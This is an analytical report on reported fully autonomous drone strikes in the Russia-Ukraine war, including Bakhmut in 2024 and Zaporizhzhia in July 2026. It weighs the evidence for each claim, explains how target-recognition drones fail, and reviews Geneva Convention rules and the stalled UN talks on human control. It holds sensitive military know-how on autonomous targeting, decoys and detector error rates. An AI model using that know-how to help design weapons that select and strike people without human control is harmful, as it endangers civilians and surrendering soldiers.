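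Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he had a commercial reason to make the claim, and he told New Scientist he would "love to operate without" Ukraine's restriction on such attacks. But a manufacturer gains little by inventing an operation that might have broken his own country's rules. Ukraine's defence ministry declined to comment. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

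Retellings have made the claim sound more certain than it is. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) changes "a couple of soldiers" to two and says that the manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings, though he was the source of the story and his word is not independent confirmation. The article does later add "if true".

It is also unclear why the test was never repeated. Tom's Hardware reports that one academic took this to mean that drones work better with people in control. Legal worries or the difficulty of judging a weapon whose attacks nobody can see would explain it equally well.

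### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

In August 2026, The New York Times published the first detailed account of the July 6 attack in Zaporizhzhia, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). It reports that a Russian drone flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The Insider names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The first reports gave two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

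The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that usually carries only a simple target lock. About six Molniyas flew in together. Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Ukrainian officials and drone specialists believe its software was then supposed to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

They reached this conclusion in stages. Air defence commanders first noticed that the drones had Nvidia modules but no antennas, and guessed that software was guiding them. Investigators then examined what was stored on a module. The findings support different parts of the claim, and outsiders have checked only some of them.

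| Finding | What it supports | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras but no antennas | No operator connected by radio | Ukrainian investigators |
| No radio signals from the group | Same | Ukrainian officials |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin module | Enough computing power to recognise objects | Times reporters photographed two, and Nvidia confirmed the model |
| Stored images of the terrain | Navigation by camera | Ukrainian officials |
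| Code showing what the drone could recognise | Selection of a target by type | Ukrainian officials |

Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, and outsiders have checked the module's presence more thoroughly than any other finding. But the module is a general-purpose computer that costs a few hundred dollars, and it could run image matching or a target lock as well as it could run software that chooses targets. The Insider reports that in August Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. The recognition code is better evidence of how the drone was meant to choose its targets.

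Investigators could read that code because the Russians hadn't encrypted it, as Katola (2026) also reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. Outsiders know what it contains only from Ukrainian officials' descriptions. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the Times article. The two wrecks officials showed reporters came from other drones.

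Without antennas, a pilot could have steered the drones only through a fibre-optic cable, which doesn't transmit radio signals either. The petrol station was 14 kilometres from the front, according to Hindustan Times, well within a cable's reach, and Beskrestnov reported in November that Russia was flying Molniyas on fibre. But several of these drones came down nearly intact, and none of the accounts mentions a cable spool, which would be hard to miss in a wreck.

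An earlier report also supports the Ukrainian account. On July 3, three days before the civilian deaths, Beskrestnov said Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to DSnews.ua's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния"* (2026). So Ukrainian officials didn't come up with the explanation after the attack. According to Gizmodo, the Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the attack.

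The drone never reached the tanks, and it is unclear whether it had chosen a target. Kramer writes that it hit a wall while trying to navigate to the petrol station, and The Insider that it failed to get round a nearby building. It may have recognised a tank and steered towards it despite the building in the way, or it may have crashed before it recognised anything. The code can show what the drone was looking for, but a record of the flight would be needed to tell whether it had found it.

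So the software probably didn't select the people who died. They were killed because a drone with no pilot flew into a building beside them, which makes the attack a weaker example of a machine choosing whom to kill than many headlines suggest.

Planners had already picked the petrol station, so it is unclear how much the drone chose for itself. Under the American directive, the tanks at that station might count as a specific group of targets that an operator had selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it came across on the way, it was autonomous.

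Kramer says that operators programmed the drone to travel to a particular station, but Hindustan Times says that they sent it to an area without designating a target and left it to find something of the right type. The same article gives the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition, under which the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. A user knows much more about the strike when the drone chooses between a pump and a tank at a chosen station than when it roams a city.

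Knowing what the drone would have done if it had found no tanks would help to settle the question, but no published account describes it. The drone might have crashed on the station's coordinates, flown on to look for tanks elsewhere or attacked something else.

### Three claims to be first

Each of these cases has been called a first. SOFX calls the Bakhmut test the first publicly acknowledged case of a fully autonomous weapon attacking people. According to Kramer, Bondar considers Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) shortens this to the first deaths that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Neither version contradicts SOFX, because the drones near Bakhmut were Ukrainian and the people who reportedly died there were soldiers.

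The V2U is harder to reconcile with Bondar's August statement, because she had written in April that its use had led to civilian casualties. However, "casualties" can include the injured, and The Insider says that no deaths had been reported from Russia's earlier tests. Her August statement also concerns documented deaths. The three victims in Zaporizhzhia have been identified by name and age, and investigators examined wreckage from the strike. If a V2U killed someone in 2025, the July attack wasn't the first of its kind, but it may still be the first with this much evidence.

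The new feature in these cases is software that picks out ordinary objects or people in a camera image. None of them would be the first use of an autonomous weapon under the broad American definition, which also covers much older radar-homing missiles.

The three parts of each claim deserve separate grades.

| Case | No operator connected | Software chose the target | Drone caused deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
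| Bakhmut, 2024 | Unconfirmed: one manufacturer's word | Unconfirmed: same | Weak: inferred from later flights |
| V2U attack, May 2025 | Weak: V2Us still had modems that summer | Weak: inferred from flight behaviour | No deaths specified |
| V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 | Strong: no means of communication | Moderate: recognition software reported | No deaths specified |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Strong: no antennas or signals | Moderate for the design, weak for this flight | Strong: three named victims |

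### Other reports from 2025 and 2026

Ukraine has continued its own experiments. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in June 2026 that the "next step" would be cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. After leaving office, he revealed that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets on their own. Meduza says no deaths from those tests have been reported.

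Some reports of drones making their own decisions concern only when to attack. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a 2025 Wall Street Journal story about three Ukrainian drones that flew to a Russian position and decided among themselves when to strike. If people had already chosen the position, the drones coordinated the attack but did not select its target.

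The most far-reaching claims concern Russia's jet-powered Geran drones. In December 2026, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleh Katkov told 24 Kanal that the Geran-5 flies to a given area, searches for objects on a stored list and attacks them by itself. He said Russia was training the software to recognise cars and city transport, and that this explained strikes near Kyiv's opera house and a shopping centre.

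Beskrestnov explained that month's strikes on Kyiv differently, saying that drones with imperfect guidance were hitting the city practically at random. A car on fire near the opera house fits either explanation, because the software could have targeted the car or the drone could have come down by chance in a street full of cars. Investigators would need the code from a Geran-5 to tell which happened, as they had for the Molniya, and Katkov cited no such evidence.

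A strike on a moving target does not prove that the drone chose it. In late September, a jet-powered drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region and killed two railway workers, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would struggle to hit a moving train, so if the locomotive was moving, something was steering the drone towards it. That could have been a pilot, a target lock or software that had chosen the locomotive on its own. Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, a senior Ukrainian air defence officer, says in the same article that it is hard to tell how widely Russia uses AI.

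OBOZ.UA reported that Rob Lee, an American specialist on the Russian military, said in December that some of Russia's AI-equipped drones operated entirely on their own while others combined automatic and remote control. He identified the Russian unit flying AI-equipped Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia as the 50th brigade. Because the drones differ in this way, what investigators find in one may not show how another was guided.

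### How these drones fail

The Zaporizhzhia attack is an example of a simple failure, in which a drone hits an obstacle on the way to its target. Software that recognises propane tanks may not recognise walls. A pilot with a radio or cable link might have steered round the building, or at least away from the people near it.

Every target detector sometimes mislabels objects, and even a low error rate can produce many wrong attacks if civilian vehicles greatly outnumber military ones. Suppose an area contains 10 army trucks and 200 civilian vehicles. A detector that finds 90 percent of the trucks and mistakes 5 percent of the civilian vehicles for army trucks will report 9 real targets and 10 false ones. A drone that attacks one of these at random is more likely to hit a civilian vehicle.

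The designer can reduce the number of false targets by requiring a higher confidence score before the drone attacks, but the drone will then find fewer real ones. If the detector now finds 60 percent of army trucks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for them, it reports 6 real targets and 2 false ones. In a city with 2,000 civilian vehicles, the same settings would produce 20 false targets and again only 6 real ones. An error rate measured at a test range is therefore a poor guide to how many civilians a drone would endanger elsewhere.

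A detector that labels vehicles correctly can still fail to distinguish military from civilian ones, because soldiers near the front often drive ordinary cars and vans, and civilians drive trucks. It can recognise a van, but the picture may not show whether the van carries ammunition or a family. A pilot looking at the same picture has the same difficulty, but may know where the van came from or ask a reconnaissance crew to follow it.

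**Surrendering and wounded soldiers.** The laws of war forbid attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Software that only detects people in uniform will still treat them as targets. Designers could train it to recognise raised hands or a white cloth, but they would have few examples to train it on, and it would have to work from a moving drone in poor light. A wounded man lying in a trench may look the same as one taking cover. Kokhanovskyy's drones attacked everything they detected, so soldiers could not surrender to them.

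**Friendly forces.** A drone that can't tell the two armies apart must reach the right area to avoid attacking its own side. In the earlier example, a cheap inertial sensor was off by 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. The quadcopters near Bakhmut flew for about that long and covered only 3 to 5 kilometres, so an error that size could have put them over Ukrainian positions. Camera navigation would reduce the risk, but the front moves, and a friendly patrol may enter an area after the crew has launched a drone to attack everyone there.

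A drone that attacks anything resembling an air defence launcher will attack a decoy, such as a wooden model, if it looks right to the drone's camera. People also fall for decoys, but they can look again from another angle or notice that the launcher hasn't moved for three days. Defenders who recover the drone's software also learn what it looks for. Once Ukrainian specialists had read the Molniya's code, petrol station owners could in principle cover their tanks or set up dummies elsewhere.

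Training material can make all these errors worse. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that Russian developers had trained the Zaporizhzhia drone in virtual reality. Simulation can easily produce thousands of pictures of propane tanks, but it may leave out the shadows, dirt, advertising boards and parked lorries at a real petrol station.

Drones with identical software may also repeat the same error. If one mistakes a water tank for a propane tank, others approaching from the same direction probably will too, whereas a group of pilots is unlikely to all make that mistake.

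A pilot can break off an attack if a bus pulls in beside the target. With terminal guidance, nobody can do so for the final part of the flight, usually less than a minute. The crew of a V2U with no modem cannot call it back after launch. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone would take 24 to 36 minutes to cover its range of 40 to 60 kilometres, and the crew could not stop the attack if a ceasefire began or a school let out during that time.

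### Error rates nobody has published

Neither Bondar's study of the V2U nor the reports on Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia give a measured error rate. According to OBOZ.UA, Lee said that Russian target recognition often produces a considerable number of false positives and that nobody should ever use it without a human. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) summarises the same remarks as "a significant number of errors", and neither outlet gives a figure.

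Ukraine's defence ministry ran tests in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Each drone had to detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on to it and hit it while the pilot kept their hands off the controls. A test like this measures how often a drone hits a target that is there. To find out how often it would attack the wrong thing, testers would have to fly it over civilian traffic, decoys and people acting out a surrender, and count every object it chose.

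Even the army that launches these drones may not know how often they go wrong. A drone without a link sends back no video, so its crew has to inspect the area afterwards, as the Ukrainians did near Bakhmut, or rely on pictures the other side publishes. Small Wars Journal warns that the lack of video and operator records also makes unlawful attacks easier to deny. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia could partly make up for the missing records because its software was readable. If the Russians encrypt the software in the next version, as Ukrainian companies already do, investigators may recover the computer without learning which targets it was set to find.

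Kramer reports that some experts think AI should one day be compulsory in weapons, because a drone that checks its target before striking is safer than a shell or an unguided bomb that falls wherever it was aimed. This could be true of a drone that goes to a chosen building and turns away if it finds something else there. It is much less likely to be true of a drone that then looks for another target, which a shell can't do. Piloted drones have also hit civilians, so human control doesn't guarantee their safety. But without error rates, nobody can say whether software would do better or worse than those pilots.

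## Rules on human control and where they gave way

The laws of war bind both Ukraine and Russia, whether a person or software steers the weapon. Each government has also taken a position on how much a machine may decide. United Nations talks on the question have gone on for more than a decade without producing a treaty.

### What an attacker has to do

The main rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objects, and must spare soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precaution requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check that the target is military and to choose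 weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. An attacker must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

None of these rules mentions software. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, argues in Small Wars Journal that the rules require human judgement as well as fast data processing. His argument is strongest for proportionality. A detector can give a confidence score for identifying an object as a truck, but the score doesn't measure the truck's military importance or how many people live beside the road.

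Target lock keeps a drone on an object the pilot has marked. The pilot can fulfil the duties to check the target and weigh the likely harm before marking it. If jamming then cuts the link, the pilot can no longer see the target or call off the attack. That alone doesn't make the attack unlawful, since a gunner can't recall a shell after firing it either.

A locked drone follows its target wherever it goes, whereas a shell falls on a place the gunner has assessed. If the drone locks on from 1 kilometre away, a truck may travel about 600 metres before impact. The pilot therefore has to consider everything the truck could reach in that time, as well as what surrounds it at the moment of the lock. This changes little on an empty road, but at the edge of a village the truck may be beside a bus stop when the drone arrives.

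Locking on later reduces this problem, but makes it more likely that a jammer will cut the link before the pilot has marked a target. The law requires only feasible precautions, so a pilot doesn't have to wait so long that the attack will probably fail. A crew that also has a fibre-optic drone has a better option, because its pilot can watch the target and call off the attack at any point before impact. In a populated area, the duty to choose the less harmful method could require that crew to use the fibre-optic drone.

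Surrender is harder to deal with. CSIS opens its 2025 study with a captured Russian soldier who says he saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. The only way for someone in his position to surrender may be to signal to a drone's operator through its camera, but no operator is watching once the drone has locked on and lost its link.

The lock may also jump to a vehicle the pilot never checked. One such error may be an accident, but a commander who knows that a tracker often jumps in traffic and keeps using it there is in a much weaker legal position. The Protocol also requires states to review new weapons for legality, and a serious review would have to measure how often the lock jumps.

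With target lock, investigators can at least ask what the pilot saw and why the pilot marked that object. Mako points out that responsibility is less clear if the software selects the target, because the developer, the manufacturer, the commander and the state all contributed to the result. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) writes in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of weapons that select their own targets will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A commander can't weigh civilian harm at an unknown place and time, and can comply with the law only by limiting the area, the duration and the types of target so tightly that every possible strike would be lawful.

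### Ukraine's restriction

Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS published its study in 2025, but it was widely shared practice that operators could override automatic functions and that people made the decision to attack. CSIS found that the military wanted as much autonomy as possible in every other task, including intelligence gathering, but had not put this aim into a written strategy.

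Mako writes that Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. He adds that the country "prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of target interception", but cites no law or order and doesn't say who issued the ban.

The Ukrainian government probably does not apply that wording literally, since doing so would outlaw terminal guidance, in which software flies the last part of an attack. The state buys guidance modules, and CSIS reported that the authorities were speeding up their formal adoption by classifying them as separate components and accepting them into official service. Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, awards units extra points for strikes with drones that carry The Fourth Law's module.

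The restriction seems to concern the decision to attack, so software may steer a drone into a target only if a person chose that target. Reading "interception" to mean that the ban covers only air defence doesn't work, because in 2026 Ukraine's defence minister publicly praised an interceptor drone whose software flies the final approach.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the manufacturer who described the unconfirmed test near Bakhmut, said he would love to work without the restriction, which is further evidence that some restriction exists. Other manufacturers don't share that wish, including Iryna Terekh, who runs the drone and missile maker Fire Point and believes a person should make the final decision.

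Without a legal definition, it is unclear what would break the rule. A pilot who marks one truck has clearly chosen a target. If the pilot instead marks a stretch of trench and the software attacks the first soldier it finds there, a ministry lawyer could argue that the pilot chose the target, while a critic could argue that the software did.

Mykhailo Fedorov's statements show how official thinking changed. In July 2025, he told RBC-Ukraine that full autonomy might be years off, but also announced grants for military AI. Within a year, he was calling drones that find and destroy their own targets the "next step", and he later revealed the tests of such systems in Crimea.

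It is unclear from Fedorov's account whether a person approved each strike in those tests. If so, the tests may have complied with the restriction. If not, Ukrainian forces violated it without the government announcing any change to the rule.

Protecting soldiers doesn't in itself require giving up that approval. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on Ukraine's experience, describes armed ground robots that held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025. Operators controlled them from safe locations, and soldiers reloaded them every 48 hours. People still decided when the robots fired, but the robots needed a working link throughout, and jamming can break that link.

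### Russia's position

Russia also endorses human control, while leaving its own forces free to define it. In September 2026, at a preparatory meeting for a UN weapons conference, a Russian delegate called human control an important element in ensuring that weapons comply with the laws of war, but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The source for his remarks is an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

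This position hardly limits what Russia can build. A crew that loads a list of target types and launches a drone with no radio can claim it exercised human control before take-off. The V2U drones without modems are therefore consistent with Russia's stated policy, but a comparable Ukrainian drone would go against Ukraine's.

Russian domestic law is unlikely to supply the missing rules on human control, since the draft AI law of March 2026 exempts defence. Russia accepts, however, that the laws of war apply in full to weapons with AI. In October 2025, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) said it attached great importance to military AI and was interested in discussing it in international forums.

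Testing the claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm requires data on how often they strike the wrong target, and Russia has published none. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 hit a wall on its way to a petrol station. This is the best-documented case so far, but one crash can't disprove a claim about average harm.

### Which drones fit the UN definition

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. It officially adopted its report on September 4, 2026, but the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day, after the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed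 stopping the clock that evening.

The report contains the group's first agreed description of these weapons. According to Lundgren and Wood, the description covers systems that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator stepping in, and do so "in a way that results in loss of life".

According to the United Nations transcript of the closing session, In den Bosch said this description should be read in terms of what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The Pentagon's directive goes by the designers' intent instead.

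He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of objects and the system determines which ones to attack, the system meets the description. Applying his reading to the drones in Ukraine gives the following results.

| Drone | Who determines the target | Does it meet the description? |
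|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with a simple target lock | Pilot marks one object | No |
| Drone that recognises vehicles but waits for the pilot to pick one | Pilot | No, unless its software could also attack without the pilot |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut, as their maker described them | Software attacks whatever it detects | Yes |
| Molniya launched at Zaporizhzhia | Planners chose the petrol station, and software probably had to pick a tank | Yes if the planners specified only "propane tanks"; arguable if they had identified the tanks at that station |

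Under a test based on capability, two recognition drones may fly identical missions, with a pilot choosing every target, yet only one may meet the description because its software has an extra mode. A software update could also change whether a drone meets the description, without any change an inspector could see from outside.

Lundgren and Wood find the description far too broad. A system built to destroy only equipment can still cause loss of life, for example when debris from its target falls on a town. The description would therefore cover some air defence systems, which few governments want to ban.

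### What the experts required, and what they cut

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. It also restricts systems that can't comply. An earlier draft, which ThePrint quoted in March, called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". A state could use such wording to argue that, in a heavily jammed area, approval before launch was the only human control the context allowed.

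Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of weapons. It also omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Those last omissions matter for the drones in Ukraine. Reliability includes how often a detector picks the wrong target, and no manufacturer or army has published that rate. Traceability would help investigators reconstruct why a drone attacked. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia could read the Molniya's target list only because the Russians had left the software unencrypted.

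Delegates raised other gaps at the preparatory meeting a week later. Panama's delegate regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France listed subjects that still needed expert work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The V2Us that reportedly left their planned route in May 2025 to attack vehicles and civilians would be an example of a system making such a change, if software rather than an operator redirected them.

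Governments interpret even the agreed words differently. Turkey's delegate said at the closing session that references to control shouldn't be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Target lock would easily satisfy that interpretation. Turkey also reads the text as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand. It gave only navigation and self-protection as examples, but a government could stretch this reading to cover a drone that searches for targets in an approved area.

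### Two more years of talks

The experts' report isn't binding, and a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was to decide the next step. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of that year. By September, 76 states supported starting treaty negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members.

Austria's delegate said at the preparatory meeting that another round of discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues. China wanted a new mandate that everyone could accept, and India wanted more time to deliberate. The American delegate didn't reject an agreement outright but asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

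Support was even broader in the UN General Assembly, where one country can't block a decision. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Mako writes that Ukraine has supported resolutions emphasising the human role in the use of force. This position matches Ukraine's official policy but not the attacks Kokhanovskyy described.

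At the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. Russian objections blocked the proposal just before 5 a.m. on November 21, after an all-night session. This account comes from the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision all the others support.

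The conference instead gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding agreement was still open. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed the United States as well as Russia for blocking stronger language.

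The new mandate is more specific than the old one, which only called for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". But the rule that defeated the treaty proposal in November still applies, so Russia can also stop the experts from recommending binding rules in 2028.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere and adopt it by majority. South Africa, India, South Korea and Russia warned against splitting the talks between forums. A treaty without Russia wouldn't bind the Russian army, and its members might leave during a war. ThePrint notes that European countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines because of the threat from Russia.

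### Interceptor drones

Ukrainian officials speak much more openly about autonomy in drones that shoot down other drones. In 2026, Fedorov announced that an interceptor had destroyed a Shahed in Kharkiv Oblast with 95 percent of the engagement automated, from launch to impact. In his description, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), the operator selects the target in software with one click, and the drone flies towards it. As it gets close, its AI recognises the target and guides the drone into it. The manufacturer, a member of the Brave1 programme, took less than a year to go from prototype to combat.

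Fedorov didn't explain how he arrived at 95 percent. It could refer to the steps or to the time they take, and a single click would be a tiny part of a flight lasting minutes. The operator still chooses the target, so this interceptor has a human in the loop. Under the Pentagon's definition it is semi-autonomous, much like an FPV drone with a target lock. Fedorov reported one success but didn't say how many attempts there were.

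The Cipher Brief reports that the Octopus, another Ukrainian interceptor, can detect and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. People set the rules of engagement in advance and supervise. The article compares this with the "operator-supervised" weapons that the Pentagon's directive permits for urgent defence, especially of fixed installations and of vehicles or ships under mass attack.

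Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 flies at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour. If an interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour meets it head-on and recognises it from 500 metres away, they collide about two seconds later. That is too little time for a pilot to approve and steer the attack. This is an argument for automating only the final approach, because the operator can choose the target minutes earlier, as in the system Fedorov described.

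Jamming is another reason for an operator to approve an interception before launch. Russia has begun putting jammers on its Shaheds to defeat cheap interceptors, and their effect grows as an interceptor closes in, so approval sent in the last kilometre might never arrive.

The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, requiring approval for every interception could lead to more deaths than letting the system fire within fractions of a second. Whether it would depends on how spread out the attack is. In the busiest months of 2026, Russia launched up to 6,500 long-range drones a month, or a little over 200 a day. If 500 drones crossed the country in an hour and 20 operators shared them equally, each operator would have about two and a half minutes per target, which is ample time to approve an interception with one click. If 30 drones converged on a power station within two minutes and only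 two operators were on duty, each would have eight seconds per target, which makes a strong case for the Octopus.

Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine already intercepts 95 percent of Shaheds, a figure unrelated to Fedorov's. If that is right, removing the click can improve results only against the few that get through and the faster jet-powered models.

The main objection is that Ukrainian planes, helicopters and long-range drones fly in the same airspace. Suppose 50 Ukrainian drones are in the air during an attack and the interceptors' software mistakes 2 percent of them for Russian ones. Ukraine would lose one of its own drones that night on average, which may be acceptable if the interceptors stop 200 Shaheds, but the same mistake with a helicopter would kill its crew.

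Commanders can reduce this risk by letting interceptors attack freely only in areas closed to crewed aircraft, though a helicopter chasing a Shahed may cross into one. They can also give every system a shared map of friendly movements, which CSIS describes as part of the Ukrainian military's long-term plan, but an interceptor can't receive map updates while its link is jammed.

Having a person approve each launch doesn't guarantee safety either. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The British defence ministry's inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile and that the battery's crew had fired in self-defence. They had little time and little information beyond what the system showed them. An interceptor operator who sees only a symbol on a screen is in a similar position, so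 approval is a useful safeguard only if the operator has some independent way to check the target.

### From intercepting drones to attacking people

The case for the Octopus doesn't transfer easily to attacks on people. A Shahed has no crew and can't surrender, and there are no civilian Shaheds for the software to confuse it with. If an interceptor misses its chance, people on the ground may die within minutes. A soldier in a trench rarely poses such an urgent threat, and it is much harder for software to tell whether he is wounded or surrendering.

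The Cipher Brief similarly recommends supervised autonomy for defence against large, fast attacks, and human decisions where there is more time and the consequences are harder to judge. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest.

The practical case for letting drones attack people without approval rests on jamming and the shortage of pilots. A pilot can't approve an attack when jamming has cut the link to the drone, and can't closely supervise 20 drones at once. An army might want such a weapon for these reasons, but they don't make it any better at recognising a civilian.

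Human approval can also weaken while the rules stay the same. The Avengers platform, part of Ukraine's Delta battlefield software, can identify up to 12,000 Russian assets a week in video from drones and other cameras. It doesn't fire weapons, and people still have to validate each target. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted staff may "rubber-stamp" what the software suggests. Checking 12,000 targets at one minute each would take 200 hours a week, the full-time work of five people. At ten minutes each, it would take 50 people. Whether approval is a real check therefore depends on how many trained people the army assigns and how much they can learn about each target in the time they have.

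The article suggests that commanders record how often people overrule the software and treat an approval rate close to 100 percent under heavy load as a warning. A high rate could also mean that the software is usually right, so an audit would need to include some deliberately wrong suggestions.

Moving from aircraft to ground targets is a fairly small technical step, since the same kind of chip can run a model that recognises Shaheds or one that recognises trucks and soldiers. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been deployed in some conflicts, though not widely. Officials are much less open about strikes on ground targets. Fedorov announced the 95 percent interceptor himself, but Ukraine's defence ministry declined to comment on the reported killings near Bakhmut, and Russia has not acknowledged the Zaporizhzhia attack.

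## How quickly control passed to machines, and how far jamming explains it

Ukraine and Russia handed different parts of the pilot's job to software at different speeds. In the table below, "first credible use" is the earliest combat use or public demonstration that someone other than the manufacturer confirmed, unless marked unconfirmed. "At scale" means routine use by many units, or use in the thousands. The delay is the time between the two.

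| Task and side | First credible use | First use at scale | State in late 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera navigation, Ukraine | May 2025, GOGOL-M carrier drone | By June 2026, middle-strike drones | In use, no count | Up to 13 months |
| Camera navigation, Russia | May 2025, V2U | Probably by October 2026, Molniya and Geran | On the Geran-4 and Geran-5 | Up to 17 months |
| Final approach, Ukraine | March 2024, demonstration | Second half of 2025, FPV drones; by spring 2026, middle-strike drones | Dozens of units use one company's guided drone | 16 to 21 months for FPV drones, about two years for middle-strike drones |
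| Final approach, Russia | Autumn 2023, Lancet | Between September 2025 and April 2026, Molniya | On all mass-produced Molniyas | Two to two and a half years |
| Choosing which drones to shoot down, Ukraine | No dated case | Not reached | The Octopus interceptor reportedly can | None yet |
| Choosing which drones to shoot down, Russia | None documented | Not reached | Unknown | None yet |
| Choosing vehicles and people, Ukraine | 2024, near Bakhmut (unconfirmed) | Not reached, if operators approve Hornet attacks | Tests in Crimea | Over two years so far |
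| Choosing vehicles and people, Russia | October 2025, V2U without a modem | July 2026, Molniya, by one official's account | In use, no count | Nine months |

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) traces Russia and Ukraine's growing effort on machine vision to at least mid-2023. This software memorises the image of a target and follows it. Russia introduced it on the Lancet-3 later in 2023. In February 2024, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, promised an equivalent, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision the next month.

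The GOGOL-M is a Ukrainian carrier drone that can release two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres away. Its maker reported the first autonomous missions in May 2025, and Fedorov said it navigated with cameras and inertial sensors. That month, a Ukrainian radio specialist described a Russian drone that matches the V2U. Russia was reportedly launching the drone 30 to 50 times a day.

The dates for use at scale are less certain. The defence journalist Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the wide adoption of guidance on Ukrainian FPV drones to 2025. The Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025, which points to adoption in the second half of the year. For middle-strike drones, Axe gives spring 2026, while RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute,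 gives late 2025.

Russia seems to have gone from first use to large-scale use much faster with target selection than with target lock. This is plausible, because a drone that already has a camera, a processor and a tracker needs mainly new software to choose its own target. But the July 2026 date for large-scale use rests on one statement by Zelensky's adviser Serhii Beskrestnov, who said Russia was using autonomous Molniya drones on a large scale but gave no number.

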